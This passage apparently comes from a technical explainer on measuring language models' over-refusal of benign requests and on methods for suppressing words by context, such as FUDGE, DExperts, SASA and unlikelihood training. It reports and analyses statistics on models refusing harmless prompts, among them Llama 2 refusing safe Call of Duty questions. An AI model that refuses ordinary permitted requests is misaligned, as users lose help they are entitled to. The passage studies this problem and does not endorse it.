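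Two annotators read each response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might warn that killing time is unsafe and then suggest things to do at the airport. The table shows full and partial refusals for the models of the time. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

| Model | Safe prompts refused (fully + partly) | Unsafe prompts refused (fully + partly) |
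|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |

Mistral 7B refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied fully with 64% of the unsafe ones. Without the table's second column, it would look like the best model. Llama 2 had the opposite problem. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed a violent or illegal act in an obviously safe setting, such as asking about killing someone in the game *Call of Duty*.

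XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B could properly answer nearly all of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. They built a larger test by having an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, write harmful requests and rewrite each one as five harmless requests on similar themes. A panel of three other language models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The test contains 80,000 safe prompts and about 600 toxic ones for contrast. A subset, Hard-1K, contains about 1,000 prompts that the panel judged safe but that at least three of the leading models had refused.

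Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on the hard and toxic sets. The rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so the models that rejected the most harmful requests generally also rejected the most harmless ones. This resembles the trade-off of a context-free penalty, where a larger b reduces both unwanted and benign uses. But the correlation is across different models, so it doesn't show that making any one model safer must make it refuse more harmless requests. Newer models in the study tended to over-refuse less than their predecessors.

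A fixed list of prompts becomes less useful as models change and as the prompts end up in training data. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) therefore generated new prompts for each model. They trained a small classifier to predict which prompts the target model would refuse. They then used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributes to a prediction, to find the tokens behind the predicted refusals. Another model wrote harmless prompts around the three highest-scoring tokens. If the classifier predicted that the target model would refuse a new prompt too, they fed that prompt back into the process. They limited each token to 50 uses so that a few strong triggers would not dominate.

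This produced 450,000 prompts across 25 models. Models in Google's Gemma family refused the most, and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models refused the least. Both Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and the word fragment "ians", triggers that a person writing test prompts by hand would be unlikely to try.

Because the procedure searches for weaknesses, its refusal rates are a poor measure of how often users are refused in ordinary conversation. Pu and colleagues also did not analyse justified refusals, so a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. Their benchmark needs to be paired with a set of harmful requests, just as XSTest pairs its safe prompts with unsafe contrasts.

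In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested the effect of single words while keeping the request the same. They took Hard-1K prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Across eight open models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing a word with little influence, as a control, changed it by at most 2 points. Even a prompt set with good contrasts doesn't isolate the effect of one word, since a safe prompt about killing a process and an unsafe one about killing a person also differ in what they request.

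The comparison comes closer to measuring over-suppression by a single word than any overall refusal rate does. If one synonym can lower refusal by 28 points, a benchmark's score depends partly on which words its writers chose, and two benchmarks on the same topics can give quite different results.

### Over-refusal rates in recent models

Developers now publish refusal rates for harmless requests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. The rates are often well below 1%. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's cards, gives rates of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Most of the harmless prompts that Opus 4.5 refused were about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

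*Section 8*, a 2026 online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.04% of benign requests about child safety, compared with 0.67% for Opus 4.6. It refused 0.01% of benign requests about disordered eating. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 describes that model's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

The trend varies by task. Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, a programming tool, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. An average over all topics could hide this change.

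An over-refusal rate that counts only the model's replies also misses benign requests blocked by separate classifiers. Anthropic runs such classifiers, which can block a request regardless of how the model would have answered it. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses. They produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's classifiers did at that model's launch, but were still more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Opus 5.

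According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic says Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than the previous version. Without a starting rate, readers can't tell whether the rate fell from, say, 2% to 0.9%, which would matter to many users, or from 0.02% to 0.009%, which would matter to very few.

Refusal rates on public benchmarks are much higher than these. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, refused 88.6% of the prompts in Hard-1K. This rate can't be compared directly with a Claude model's 0.05%, because the developers used different prompts and Hard-1K consists of prompts that several earlier models refused.

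Independent comparisons on a common set of tests would be more informative. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines four public evaluations with one of its own and measures both how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they answer harmless ones. Any such combined score should still be reported with both rates, because a simple average would give the same score to a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones as to a model that refuses 80% and answers 99%.

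### Probability on innocent text

An evaluator can also measure over-suppression without generating any text. The evaluator collects innocent passages in which people used the listed word, then computes the probability the model gives the word at each of those positions, with and without the penalty. The pages about same-sex marriage that the C4 list removed would suit a test of "gay" or "lesbian". This method covers benign uses that nobody requested by name, and the evaluator doesn't have to judge whether a reply was a refusal.

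The calculation has to focus on the listed words, because an average over all tokens hides rare losses. The usual summary is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose "kill" occurs once in every 10,000 tokens of innocent text and the penalty always lowers its probability from 0.80 to 0.068. The loss at each occurrence is log(0.80/0.068), or about 2.46. Spread over 10,000 tokens, this raises perplexity only from 14.450 to 14.454, even though the model has almost stopped using the word.

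Measuring only where the listed word appears solves this problem, although the raw loss in log-probability has the same flaw as the drop in use. The penalty of 4 lowers the log-probability of "kill" by 2.46 in the instruction and by 3.65 in the threat. Adding the rise in the reference token's log-probability brings both figures to 4.

Under a hard ban, a single banned token makes a passage's perplexity infinite, so it is more useful to count how many innocent passages contain one.

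The method's main weakness is that it treats one person's wording as the only correct one, so it overstates the damage from suppressing words that have good substitutes, such as "kill" in a computer manual.

### Diversity and judged quality

Studies of word penalties often report whether the output is still varied and well written. Paech and colleagues measured variety by averaging several statistics, most of which compare the number of different words or phrases with the total. They set the unmodified model's score to 100. For quality, they asked GPT-5 to rate each story on spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality.

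These measures detect broad damage well. Gemma 3 12B's quality score fell from 67.8 with no intervention to 28 with a token ban on 8,000 patterns. Direct preference optimisation, a common method of training on preferred and rejected outputs, lowered quality to 54.6 and diversity to 73.9 with a list of the same length.

The loss of one rare word is far too small for the diversity statistics to detect. One of them counts the different words in each stretch of 500 words. If a typical stretch contains 280 different words, losing one lowers the count by 0.36%. A word that occurs once in 10,000 words appears in about one stretch in 20, so losing it lowers the average count by less than 0.02%, and not at all if a synonym not already in the stretch replaces it. In the same study, diversity scores differed by several points between versions of the same training method.

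A penalty can raise the diversity score while removing words. With a list of 2,000 patterns, Paech and colleagues' training method eliminated 92% of the listed phrases, and diversity rose slightly to 101. That is a good result for clichés, because varied wording replaces repeated wording. But the score would be just as high if a few of the removed words had been the right ones.

The quality ratings can also miss over-suppression. GPT-5 saw the writing prompt and one story, but not the story that the model would have written without the penalty. None of its criteria concerned the choice of a particular word, so a fluent story about a weaver that never mentions a tapestry could receive full marks.

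### Labels, judges and familiar prompts

The results of refusal-based tests also depend on how the evaluator identifies refusals. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues compared this method and a GPT-4 judge with their own reading of the replies. For Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the annotators found full or partial refusals on 59.6% of the safe prompts, while phrase matching found them on 48.4% and GPT-4 on 36.0%. In one false match, a reply about disposing of a dead hamster began by saying sorry for the loss.

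All three methods ranked the five model versions in the same order, so automatic labels were good enough for ranking, but they were much less reliable for estimating the refusal rate. The rate also depends on how a refusal is defined. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it declines and then answers anyway, whereas *XSTest* classes such replies as partial refusals. Counting only full refusals lowers Llama 2's rate from 59.6% to 38%.

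Labelling errors matter most when refusals are rare. Pu and colleagues checked 500 of their automatic labels by hand and found that 94% of the replies labelled as refusals were refusals (precision) and that the labels caught 91% of all refusals (recall). If half the replies in that sample were refusals, the labels wrongly flagged about 6% of the other half. At the same error rates, if the true refusal rate were 1%, the measured rate would be 6.7%, and most of the flagged replies would not be refusals. Measuring a rate of 0.05% requires a far more accurate judge, or a person who reads every apparent refusal.

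Measuring over-refusal also requires deciding which requests are benign. In *OR-Bench*, the three-model panel approved 96% of the prompts that experts considered safe, but also 16% of those they considered toxic. Since few of the candidate prompts were toxic, Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the approved prompts were toxic. The share in Hard-1K could be higher, because the set includes only prompts that several models refused, and models refuse toxic prompts more often. If a toxic prompt were ten times as likely as a safe one to be refused by several models, the share would rise from 1.8% to about 15%, unless further screening removed some of the toxic prompts. Correct refusals of the toxic prompts that remained would be counted as over-refusal.

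Cui and colleagues noticed that the panel's models were sometimes oversensitive to certain keywords, the same fault the benchmark was meant to detect, and flagged prompts that usually led to safe answers. To correct for this, they had a model without safety training answer the flagged prompts, and returned a prompt to the safe set if the panel judged its answer harmless.

Some disagreements about what is benign have no technical solution. Röttger and colleagues class a question about staging a massacre for a television programme as safe, but accept that a developer may reasonably refuse it to stop people from disguising harmful requests as fiction. A screenwriting service could therefore count the refusal as over-suppression, while a general chatbot could count it as correct.

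Scores can also mislead when a model has seen the test prompts in training. It can learn to answer the published examples of "kill" without learning to recognize benign uses in general. Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest, but the score alone does not show whether this reflected better judgment, exposure to the prompts in training, or both. Newly generated prompts, such as those of Pu and colleagues, reduce the problem only until they become public and can enter training data.

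### How many prompts are enough?

Small samples limit what a test can show about any one word or type of use. Without a system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 2 of XSTest's 25 prompts about words with two meanings, or 8%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of such a proportion. With p as the observed proportion, n as the number of prompts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

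[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.08 and n = 25, the expression becomes (0.157 ± 0.131) / 1.154, which gives an interval of about 2% to 25% for the true refusal rate. The same model fully refused 35 of all 250 safe prompts, or 14%, and with this larger sample the interval narrows to between 10% and 19%.

These intervals are calculated as if the prompts were a random sample of safe requests, but Röttger and colleagues chose them for variety, and some are much less likely than others to come from real users. The intervals therefore account for sampling error but not for the difference between the test prompts and ordinary use.

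Collecting several responses to each prompt gives a better estimate of how often a model refuses that request. Röttger and colleagues collected one response per prompt and found that tiny changes in wording could turn a refusal into an answer. Zhang and colleagues collected at least ten. But ten answers to one question about killing a process still test only one benign use of "kill".

Measuring very low refusal rates requires very large tests. On a test of 1,000 prompts, a model with a refusal rate of 0.05% would refuse an average of 0.5 prompts per run, and a model with a rate of 0.23% would refuse an average of 2.3, so a single run could rank them in the wrong order. If a model refuses none of n prompts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true refusal rate is roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, an evaluator would therefore need about 6,000 benign prompts with no refusals.

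## How can a penalty follow the context while text is generated?

A penalty can follow the context if its size depends on how the text is likely to turn out. For each possible next token, the software estimates the chance that the finished text will be acceptable and lowers the token's probability when that chance is low. Bayes' theorem gives the right size for the adjustment. The exact calculation takes far too much computation for a real language model, so practical methods use estimates, and they leave benign uses alone only where the estimate is good.

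### The ideal rule

Let A be the event that the finished text is acceptable, by whatever standard the developer has chosen. The goal is to generate text just as the model would, except that unacceptable texts never occur. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of the next token v:

p(v | prefix, A) = p(v | prefix) × P(A | prefix, v) / P(A | prefix)

The first factor is the model's ordinary probability for v. The second is the chance that the text will be acceptable if v comes next, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. The denominator is the same for every token and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of logits:

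new logit of v = z(v | prefix) + log P(A | prefix, v)

The ideal penalty is therefore −log P(A | prefix, v). This is a special case of the correction log Z that Cohen and colleagues derived, with the probability that the text is acceptable replacing the exponential of the reward. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) uses the standard Bayesian terms, in which the language model supplies the prior and a second model that judges the text supplies the likelihood.

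To continue the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose the instruction about the hung program has a 99% chance of being acceptable whichever word comes next. The rule then leaves the probability of "kill" at 80%. For the threat, suppose the chance of being acceptable is 2% after "kill" and 40% after any other word. "Kill" gets a weight of 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, and the other words together get 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. The probability of "kill" therefore falls from 30% to about 2%.

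If every possible next token leaves the text equally likely to be unacceptable, the rule changes nothing, however bad the prefix already is, because it depends only on how tokens differ in that likelihood.

The average over continuations is hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁸ ways to continue a text by 20 tokens. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* that the exact rule would require scoring every continuation with the judge, and that even the probability of a text ending in the word "love" is intractable.

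An exact alternative that avoids the calculation is to let the model write a complete draft, ask a judge whether it is acceptable, and start again if it is not. This takes 1 / P(A | prefix) drafts on average, or about 1.05 if 95% of drafts are acceptable and 50 if 2% are. This method suits short replies in which unwanted text is rare, but the user has to wait until a whole draft passes.

### What a banned-word list leaves out

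A banned-word list replaces P(A | prefix, v) with one constant per word, whatever the prefix. The constant is 0 under a hard ban, e^(−b) under a soft ban, and 1 for words that are not on the list.

The list also doesn't account for what a word leads to. This matters even if the developer wants to exclude every listed word in every sense. A then means that no listed word occurs anywhere, and the ideal rule also lowers the probability of allowed tokens that tend to lead to listed ones. Suppose "catatonic" is listed and, after some prefix, "cat" would continue as "catatonic" nine times out of ten. The ideal rule multiplies the probability of "cat" by about 0.1 before rescaling. Sequence matching acts only after "cat" is written, a weakness that Ahmed and colleagues call myopic.

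### A classifier of unfinished text

The most direct approach is to train a classifier to estimate P(A | prefix, v). Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, took texts with a known label, such as formal or informal, cut each one off at every possible point, and gave each fragment the label of the complete text. From these fragments a small classifier learned to predict how a text would turn out. During generation, FUDGE applies the rule almost as it stands:

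new probability of v ∝ p(v | prefix) × classifier's estimate of P(A | prefix, v)

To save time, it considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

Yang and Klein tested how well FUDGE kept GPT-2 Medium on a topic, and compared it with a context-free method that added a fixed bonus to the logit of every word on a topic list. They counted the distinct related words in each 80-token text that were not on the list. The average was 0.59 with FUDGE, 0.22 with the unmodified model and 0.14 with the fixed bonus. The bonus often made the model repeat the listed words, and human raters scored the resulting texts 2.50 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE. In one text about space, the model with FUDGE wrote of a "mysterious ship" before mentioning Earth, although "ship" was not on the list.

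This is good evidence that looking ahead helps, but weaker evidence against banned-word lists, because a fixed bonus can make the model repeat a favoured word in a loop, while a fixed penalty on the same word cannot.

FUDGE was fast for its time. It produced all 420 texts in 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while an earlier method that adjusted the model's internal activations took a few hours. However, the developer needs a separate classifier for each property, and each classifier learns how its training texts tend to end. Yang and Klein trained the topic classifier on ten million texts from GPT-2 Medium itself, so it learned from the kinds of endings the model produces. A classifier trained on people's comments would learn how people finish sentences, which may differ from how the model finishes them.

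### Two contrasting models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, estimated the adjustment by comparing two language models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments (the expert) and another on about 160,000 toxic ones (the anti-expert). Each model computes its own logits for the next token, and the difference between them adjusts those of the model that writes the text:

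new logit of v = z(v | prefix) + α × [z⁺(v | prefix) − z⁻(v | prefix)]

Here z⁺ comes from the expert, z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. The penalty is large when the anti-expert assigns a word a much higher probability than the expert does. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the anti-expert gives "her" more weight relative to "his" than the expert does, so DExperts shifts probability towards "his". A banned-word list could not include "her" without also blocking its innocent uses.

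The formula resembles the ideal rule but differs in a way that matters for benign uses. If the two models perfectly represented acceptable and unacceptable text, Bayes' theorem would give

p⁺(v | prefix) / p⁻(v | prefix) = odds(A | prefix, v) / odds(A | prefix)

DExperts therefore multiplies a token's probability by the odds of an acceptable text, raised to the power α, whereas the ideal rule multiplies it by the probability of an acceptable text. The odds can differ widely between two words that are both almost certainly safe. Suppose the instruction about the hung program is acceptable 98% of the time after "kill" and 99.5% of the time after any other word. The ideal rule leaves the probability of "kill" at 0.80. DExperts uses the odds, which are 49 to 1 and 199 to 1. With α = 2, the value that Liu and colleagues used, it lowers the probability of "kill" to about 0.20. These numbers are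 invented and real experts are imperfect, but the example suggests that DExperts can penalise a word heavily for a very small risk.

GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52.0% of ordinary prompts. DExperts lowered that share to 12.8%, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4. Human raters saw a smaller benefit. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. Part of the gap probably arises because the automatic measure uses the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters compared randomly chosen ones.

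The method needs little data, since experts trained on a set with only about 650 toxic comments matched the strongest earlier method that Liu and colleagues tested. Its main drawback is the extra computation, because three models have to run for every token, although the two experts can be much smaller than the model they steer.

### A boundary inside the model

A language model already represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and a method can read the context from there without running another model. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, passed two million labelled comments through the model and computed the average representation of the toxic ones and of the non-toxic ones. They then drew a flat boundary halfway between the two averages. Their method, SASA, measures which side of the boundary the text would be on after each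 candidate token, and how far from it:

m(v, prefix) = w · [g(prefix + v) − c] / |w|

new logit of v = z(v | prefix) + β × softmax(m)(v)

Here g is the model's representation of the text ending in v, c is the midpoint between the two averages, and w points towards the non-toxic side, adjusted for how widely the comments are spread. The softmax turns the distances into shares that add up to 1, so the strength β can be as high as 500.

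MIT's *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025) gives an example in which SASA chooses the twelfth token of a sentence. SASA takes about ten plausible candidates, adds each in turn to the eleven existing tokens, and measures the position of the whole phrase. Ching-Yun Ko, the lead author, said they chose this design because whether words are benign depends on the context.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on prompts that readily lead to toxic text. In Reward-Augmented Decoding, a second model rates the candidates. Toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.

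| Method, at its strongest setting | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.870 | 5.28 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding | 0.481 | 7.33 |
| SASA | 0.426 | 7.20 |
| SASA plus a hard ban on 403 words | 0.178 | 19.66 |

SASA did slightly better than the second model on these prompts, but not on ordinary ones, where Reward-Augmented Decoding had a toxicity of 0.143 at a perplexity of 6.41 and SASA had a toxicity of 0.146 at a perplexity of 7.34.

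The last row combines SASA with the word list that Google used to filter C4. The ban removed a great deal of toxic text that SASA had left in, at least by the scores of an automatic toxicity classifier, but perplexity nearly tripled. In the earlier test on Llama 3 8B, banning a list of swearwords barely changed perplexity. Many of the prompts here are full of swearing, so the banned words were probably often among the most natural continuations.

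SASA adds little running time to a large model. Generating the Llama 2 texts took 3.1 hours with SASA, 2.9 without it and 5.6 with Reward-Augmented Decoding. SASA raised memory use from 15.5 to 17.3 gigabytes. Ko and colleagues had not optimised any of the methods, so the differences are only a rough guide.

How well the boundary protects benign uses depends on how the comments are labeled. Ko and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity label was above zero, while Liu and colleagues, using the same collection of comments, required at least half the annotators to agree that it was toxic. SASA's toxic group therefore includes many comments that most readers would find acceptable, which could place the boundary too far into innocent text. Both studies measured toxicity and fluency, but neither measured how often innocent uses of a word survived, so their results don't show whether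 this happened.

### What newer methods have added

Work since 2025 has concentrated on estimating the future more accurately or more cheaply. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, made the exact average possible by simplifying both the judge and the language model. Their judge gives every token a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights together. The chance of an acceptable text then splits into parts:

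P(A | prefix, v) = (weights of the prefix) × w(v) × (average product of the weights still to come)

The first part is the same for every candidate. The second is a soft ban, with one constant per token. Only the third depends on how the text is likely to continue. To compute it, TRACE uses a hidden Markov model, a simple model of text that summarizes what has been written so far as probabilities over a fixed set of hidden states. Weng and colleagues train it once to imitate the language model, and it can then average over all possible continuations without listing them.

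Generation with TRACE takes only about 10% longer, and Weng and colleagues report lower toxicity than with earlier methods on GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2B. TRACE is also quick to adapt to a new property, since they fitted classifiers for the speaking styles of 76 characters in about three seconds each.

But the judge itself still ignores context. "Kill" has the same weight in the instruction and in the threat, and TRACE can separate them only if the words likely to follow have different weights. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that real properties of text do not break down fully into token weights. The good results may therefore reflect how often toxicity depends on particular words as much as they reflect the method.

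Ahmed, Belem and colleagues instead kept a judge that reads the whole text. They give the example "he's got some attitude!", whose snarky tone does not come from any one word. For each likely next token, their method, SConE, uses a second model to fill in a rough continuation, which the judge scores. SConE then uses the gradient of that score, which indicates how the score would change if the words changed slightly, to estimate the average score of similar continuations, and multiplies the token's probability by this estimate.

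In tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues report that more than 95% of the generated texts had the required property, with no loss of quality as measured by perplexity. But the estimate covers only sentences similar to one sample continuation. If the sample after "kill" is a threat, the similar sentences will be threats too, even if most real continuations would have been about computers. SConE also has to simulate and judge a continuation for every candidate at every step, which is much more work than looking up a constant penalty.

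A third approach keeps each token's score fixed and uses the context only to choose the candidates. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAI, which scores each token by how much more often it occurs in text with the desired style than in other text. At each step, SWAI looks only at tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability and adds the same bonus to those with the highest scores, so a polite word gets no bonus where it would make no sense.

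This protects a word only if it has no plausible alternative. Suppose "kill" is harmless in the instruction and has a probability of 0.80, while "end" has 0.10. If only "end" scores high enough for a bonus of 1.5, the best setting in one of the tests, "kill" falls to 0.59 and "end" rises to 0.33.

On politeness, a GPT-4o judge assigned 77.2% of SWAI's texts from Llama 3.1 8B to the intended class, compared with 68.8% for DExperts, but SWAI's texts had higher perplexity, at 25.9 against 15.6. SWAI's lead on reading level was much larger, 84.5% to 35.1%, but DExperts did no better than chance among the three levels, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of fixed scores. The toxicity results are also a poor guide to suppression, because An and colleagues required the methods to produce toxic text on request as well as avoid it.

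### Writing the phrase and then going back

The Antislop sampler of Paech and colleagues avoids predicting the future by letting it happen. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes normally, while the software stores the probabilities at each position and checks the text for banned strings after each token.
2. When a complete banned string appears, the software returns to the position of its first token.
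3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It draws again from the adjusted probabilities, after removing every token that is less than a set fraction as likely as the top one (the min-p filter).

If the sampler draws the same token again, it keeps the string and ignores it at that position from then on, because otherwise it could loop forever. The word check in the Taboo study also ran only after a word was complete, but it then blocked that word's first token outright.

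The sampler can also ban sentence patterns, which a list of tokens cannot describe. Paech and colleagues used it to eliminate "not x, but y" constructions from the output of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The sampler also removed every phrase on their lists of stock phrases from Gemma 3 12B's stories, and the quality ratings rose slightly.

Any strength below 1 gives a soft ban, which Paech and colleagues illustrate with the word "tapestry". A user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model begins "The art of Tapestry". The word is on the list, so the sampler goes back to the point just before it. "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99 there, and the next candidate, "Mural", had 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the sampler divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" is now about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", below the filter's threshold of 10%, so the filter removes it. "Tapestry"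 is the only candidate left, so the sampler chooses it again.

In the same example with s = 0.4, the sampler divides the probability of "Tapestry", 0.99, by 10,000. The result is 0.000099, which makes "Mural" about five times as likely as "Tapestry". Both pass the filter. If they were the only candidates, the sampler would choose "Tapestry" about one time in six. Other tokens share the remaining probability of 0.0095, and any above 0.00005 would also pass, so the real chance is lower.

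This matters because 0.4 is the setting that did best in the requested-use test. Copying a phrase from the prompt can give its first token a lead of more than 10,000 to one over any alternative, but in the tapestry example the lead is only about 2,000 to one. A word is certain to survive when

p(word's first token) / p(next candidate) > 10^(10s) / m

where m is the filter's threshold. With m = 0.1, the lead has to exceed 1,000 at s = 0.2 and 100,000 at s = 0.4.

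The next table applies the same calculation to "kill", using the invented probabilities from before.

| Word and context | Probability of the word | Best alternative | Result at s = 0.2 | Result at s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tapestry", essay on weaving | 0.99 | "Mural", 0.0005 | Always kept | "Mural" five times as likely |
| "kill", computer instruction | 0.80 | "end", 0.10 | Removed | Removed |
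| "kill", threat | 0.30 | "hurt", 0.14 | Removed | Removed |

Even at the weaker setting, the sampler removes "kill" from the instruction as well as from the threat. In the instruction, the probability of "kill" falls to 0.008, which is 8% of the probability of "end" and so below the filter's threshold. The only context the sampler uses is the model's confidence that nothing else fits, so it does not account for whether the use is harmful.

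Confidence is a reasonable guide when a user has asked for a particular word, but a poor one when the word has a close synonym, because the model then splits its probability between the two and the penalty suppresses the benign use. Confidence can also mislead with clichés, which Paech and colleagues describe as patterns that the model strongly prefers. If the model is almost certain to name a princess Elara, the name passes. A threat also passes if the model gives "kill" a probability of 0.999 and no other token more than 0.0004.

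These losses matter less in story writing, the sampler's original purpose, because a story rarely depends on one stock phrase. The same settings would be riskier for a list of medical or legal terms, where the model can treat two words as near-synonyms even though they mean different things to the reader.

The sampler is also slow, because each return to an earlier position discards finished work, and with a long list this can happen hundreds of times in one text. Paech and colleagues measured a 69% loss of throughput with 1,000 banned patterns and a 96% loss with 8,000, so generation would take about 3 times as long with the shorter list and 25 times as long with the longer one. They call these figures worst cases because few applications need such long lists. Part of the loss comes from their software, which generates text in chunks and checks for banned strings only at the end of each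 chunk. A short list of rare words would trigger few returns and slow generation much less. For long lists, Paech and colleagues recommend training the suppression into the model instead.

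## How can a model be trained to avoid a token only where it is unwanted?

A developer can train a penalty into a model by marking tokens as negative candidates, whose probability the training loss lowers at a given position. The methods below all calculate this penalty from the model's probabilities or logits at a particular prefix, so they can teach the model to avoid a word in one context and keep it in another. Whether they do depends mainly on how the developer chooses the candidates.

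### The unlikelihood loss

The unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues adds up one term for each negative candidate c:

unlikelihood loss = −Σ log(1 − p(c | prefix))

A candidate with a probability of 0.80 adds 1.61 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01. During training, the developer multiplies this loss by a strength α and adds it to the ordinary loss, which is −log p of the token that comes next in the training text.

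The derivative of the loss gives the size of the push on the candidate's logit z. A small rise in z raises p at the rate p(1 − p), so with a single candidate

d(loss)/dz = [1 / (1 − p)] × p(1 − p) = p

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative. The downward push on the candidate therefore equals its probability, which is 0.80 for "kill" in the instruction about the hung program and 0.30 in the threat. The other tokens together receive an equal upward push, divided in proportion to their probabilities. In the instruction, "end" has half of the remaining 0.20 probability, so it receives half of the upward push, or 0.40.

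The push weakens as the token becomes rarer. If each training step moves the logit in proportion to the push, and nothing else changes, lowering the token's probability from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many steps as lowering it from 10% to 1%. This prevents large changes to the model over tokens it rarely uses, but it also makes an unwanted token slow to suppress further once it is rare.

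Ordinary training already pushes down every token other than the actual next one, with a push equal to the token's probability, p. Unlikelihood training increases that push to (1 + α)p for the negative candidates.

This makes it possible to work out what a plain word list would teach. Suppose "kill" is a negative candidate at every position except where the training text really does use it. If "kill" follows a certain prefix in a share q of cases, the upward and downward pushes balance when

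q(1 − p) = (1 − q)(1 + α)p

and therefore

p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] / (1 + α)

If the model fits the training data perfectly, training divides the odds of "kill" by 1 + α after every prefix, even though the loss uses the word's probability in each context. This equals a context-free penalty of b = log(1 + α), which is 0.69 when α is 1. Matching the penalty of 4 in the earlier examples requires an α of about 54. If "kill" is instead a candidate only in threats, its odds in the instruction don't change, as long as the model can tell the two kinds of prefix apart.

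### From repeated words to contradictions

Welleck and colleagues designed the loss to reduce repetition. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the word sequences in their model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The candidates for the penalty were all tokens that had already appeared in the text, except the actual next token. The exception matters because 49% of the tokens in human text had also appeared in the preceding 128 words, so without it training would have penalised about half of ordinary writing.

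These candidates depend only on which words the prefix contains, much as with a repetition penalty. The researchers also had the model write its own continuations and penalised the tokens in repeated sequences. This trains the model on its own mistakes, which may never occur in human text. Fewer than 1,500 updates reduced repetition substantially.

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) gave each candidate a weight β and used the same loss with several ways of choosing candidates. One method penalised repeated sequences in the model's own replies. On a task that asks for long answers to questions, the share of repeats within an answer fell from 61.7% to 5.5%, while perplexity rose only from 21.0 to 21.4.

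Another version targeted words that the model uses too often overall. Its weight was

β(c) = p_model(c) × log[p_model(c) / p_human(c)]

where p_model and p_human are the word's overall frequencies in the model's text and in human text. With this method, Li and colleagues lowered the share of very common words by 9 percentage points, to the human level, at a small cost in perplexity. But the weight is the same in every sentence. A word that the model overuses in small talk gets an equally high weight in a sentence that needs it.

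To reduce contradictions, the researchers used pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent or contradictory. If a speaker has said "I am a vegetarian", the reply "I love steak" is a negative example, although it would be a good reply from someone else. The label depends on context, but it applies to the whole reply, so the loss lowers the probability of every token in it, including "I" and "love". Ordinary training on consistent replies raises the probability of such common words again, but not that of "steak" after the remark about vegetarianism. Li and colleagues report that this training made their dialogue models more consistent.

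### Negation and the missing context

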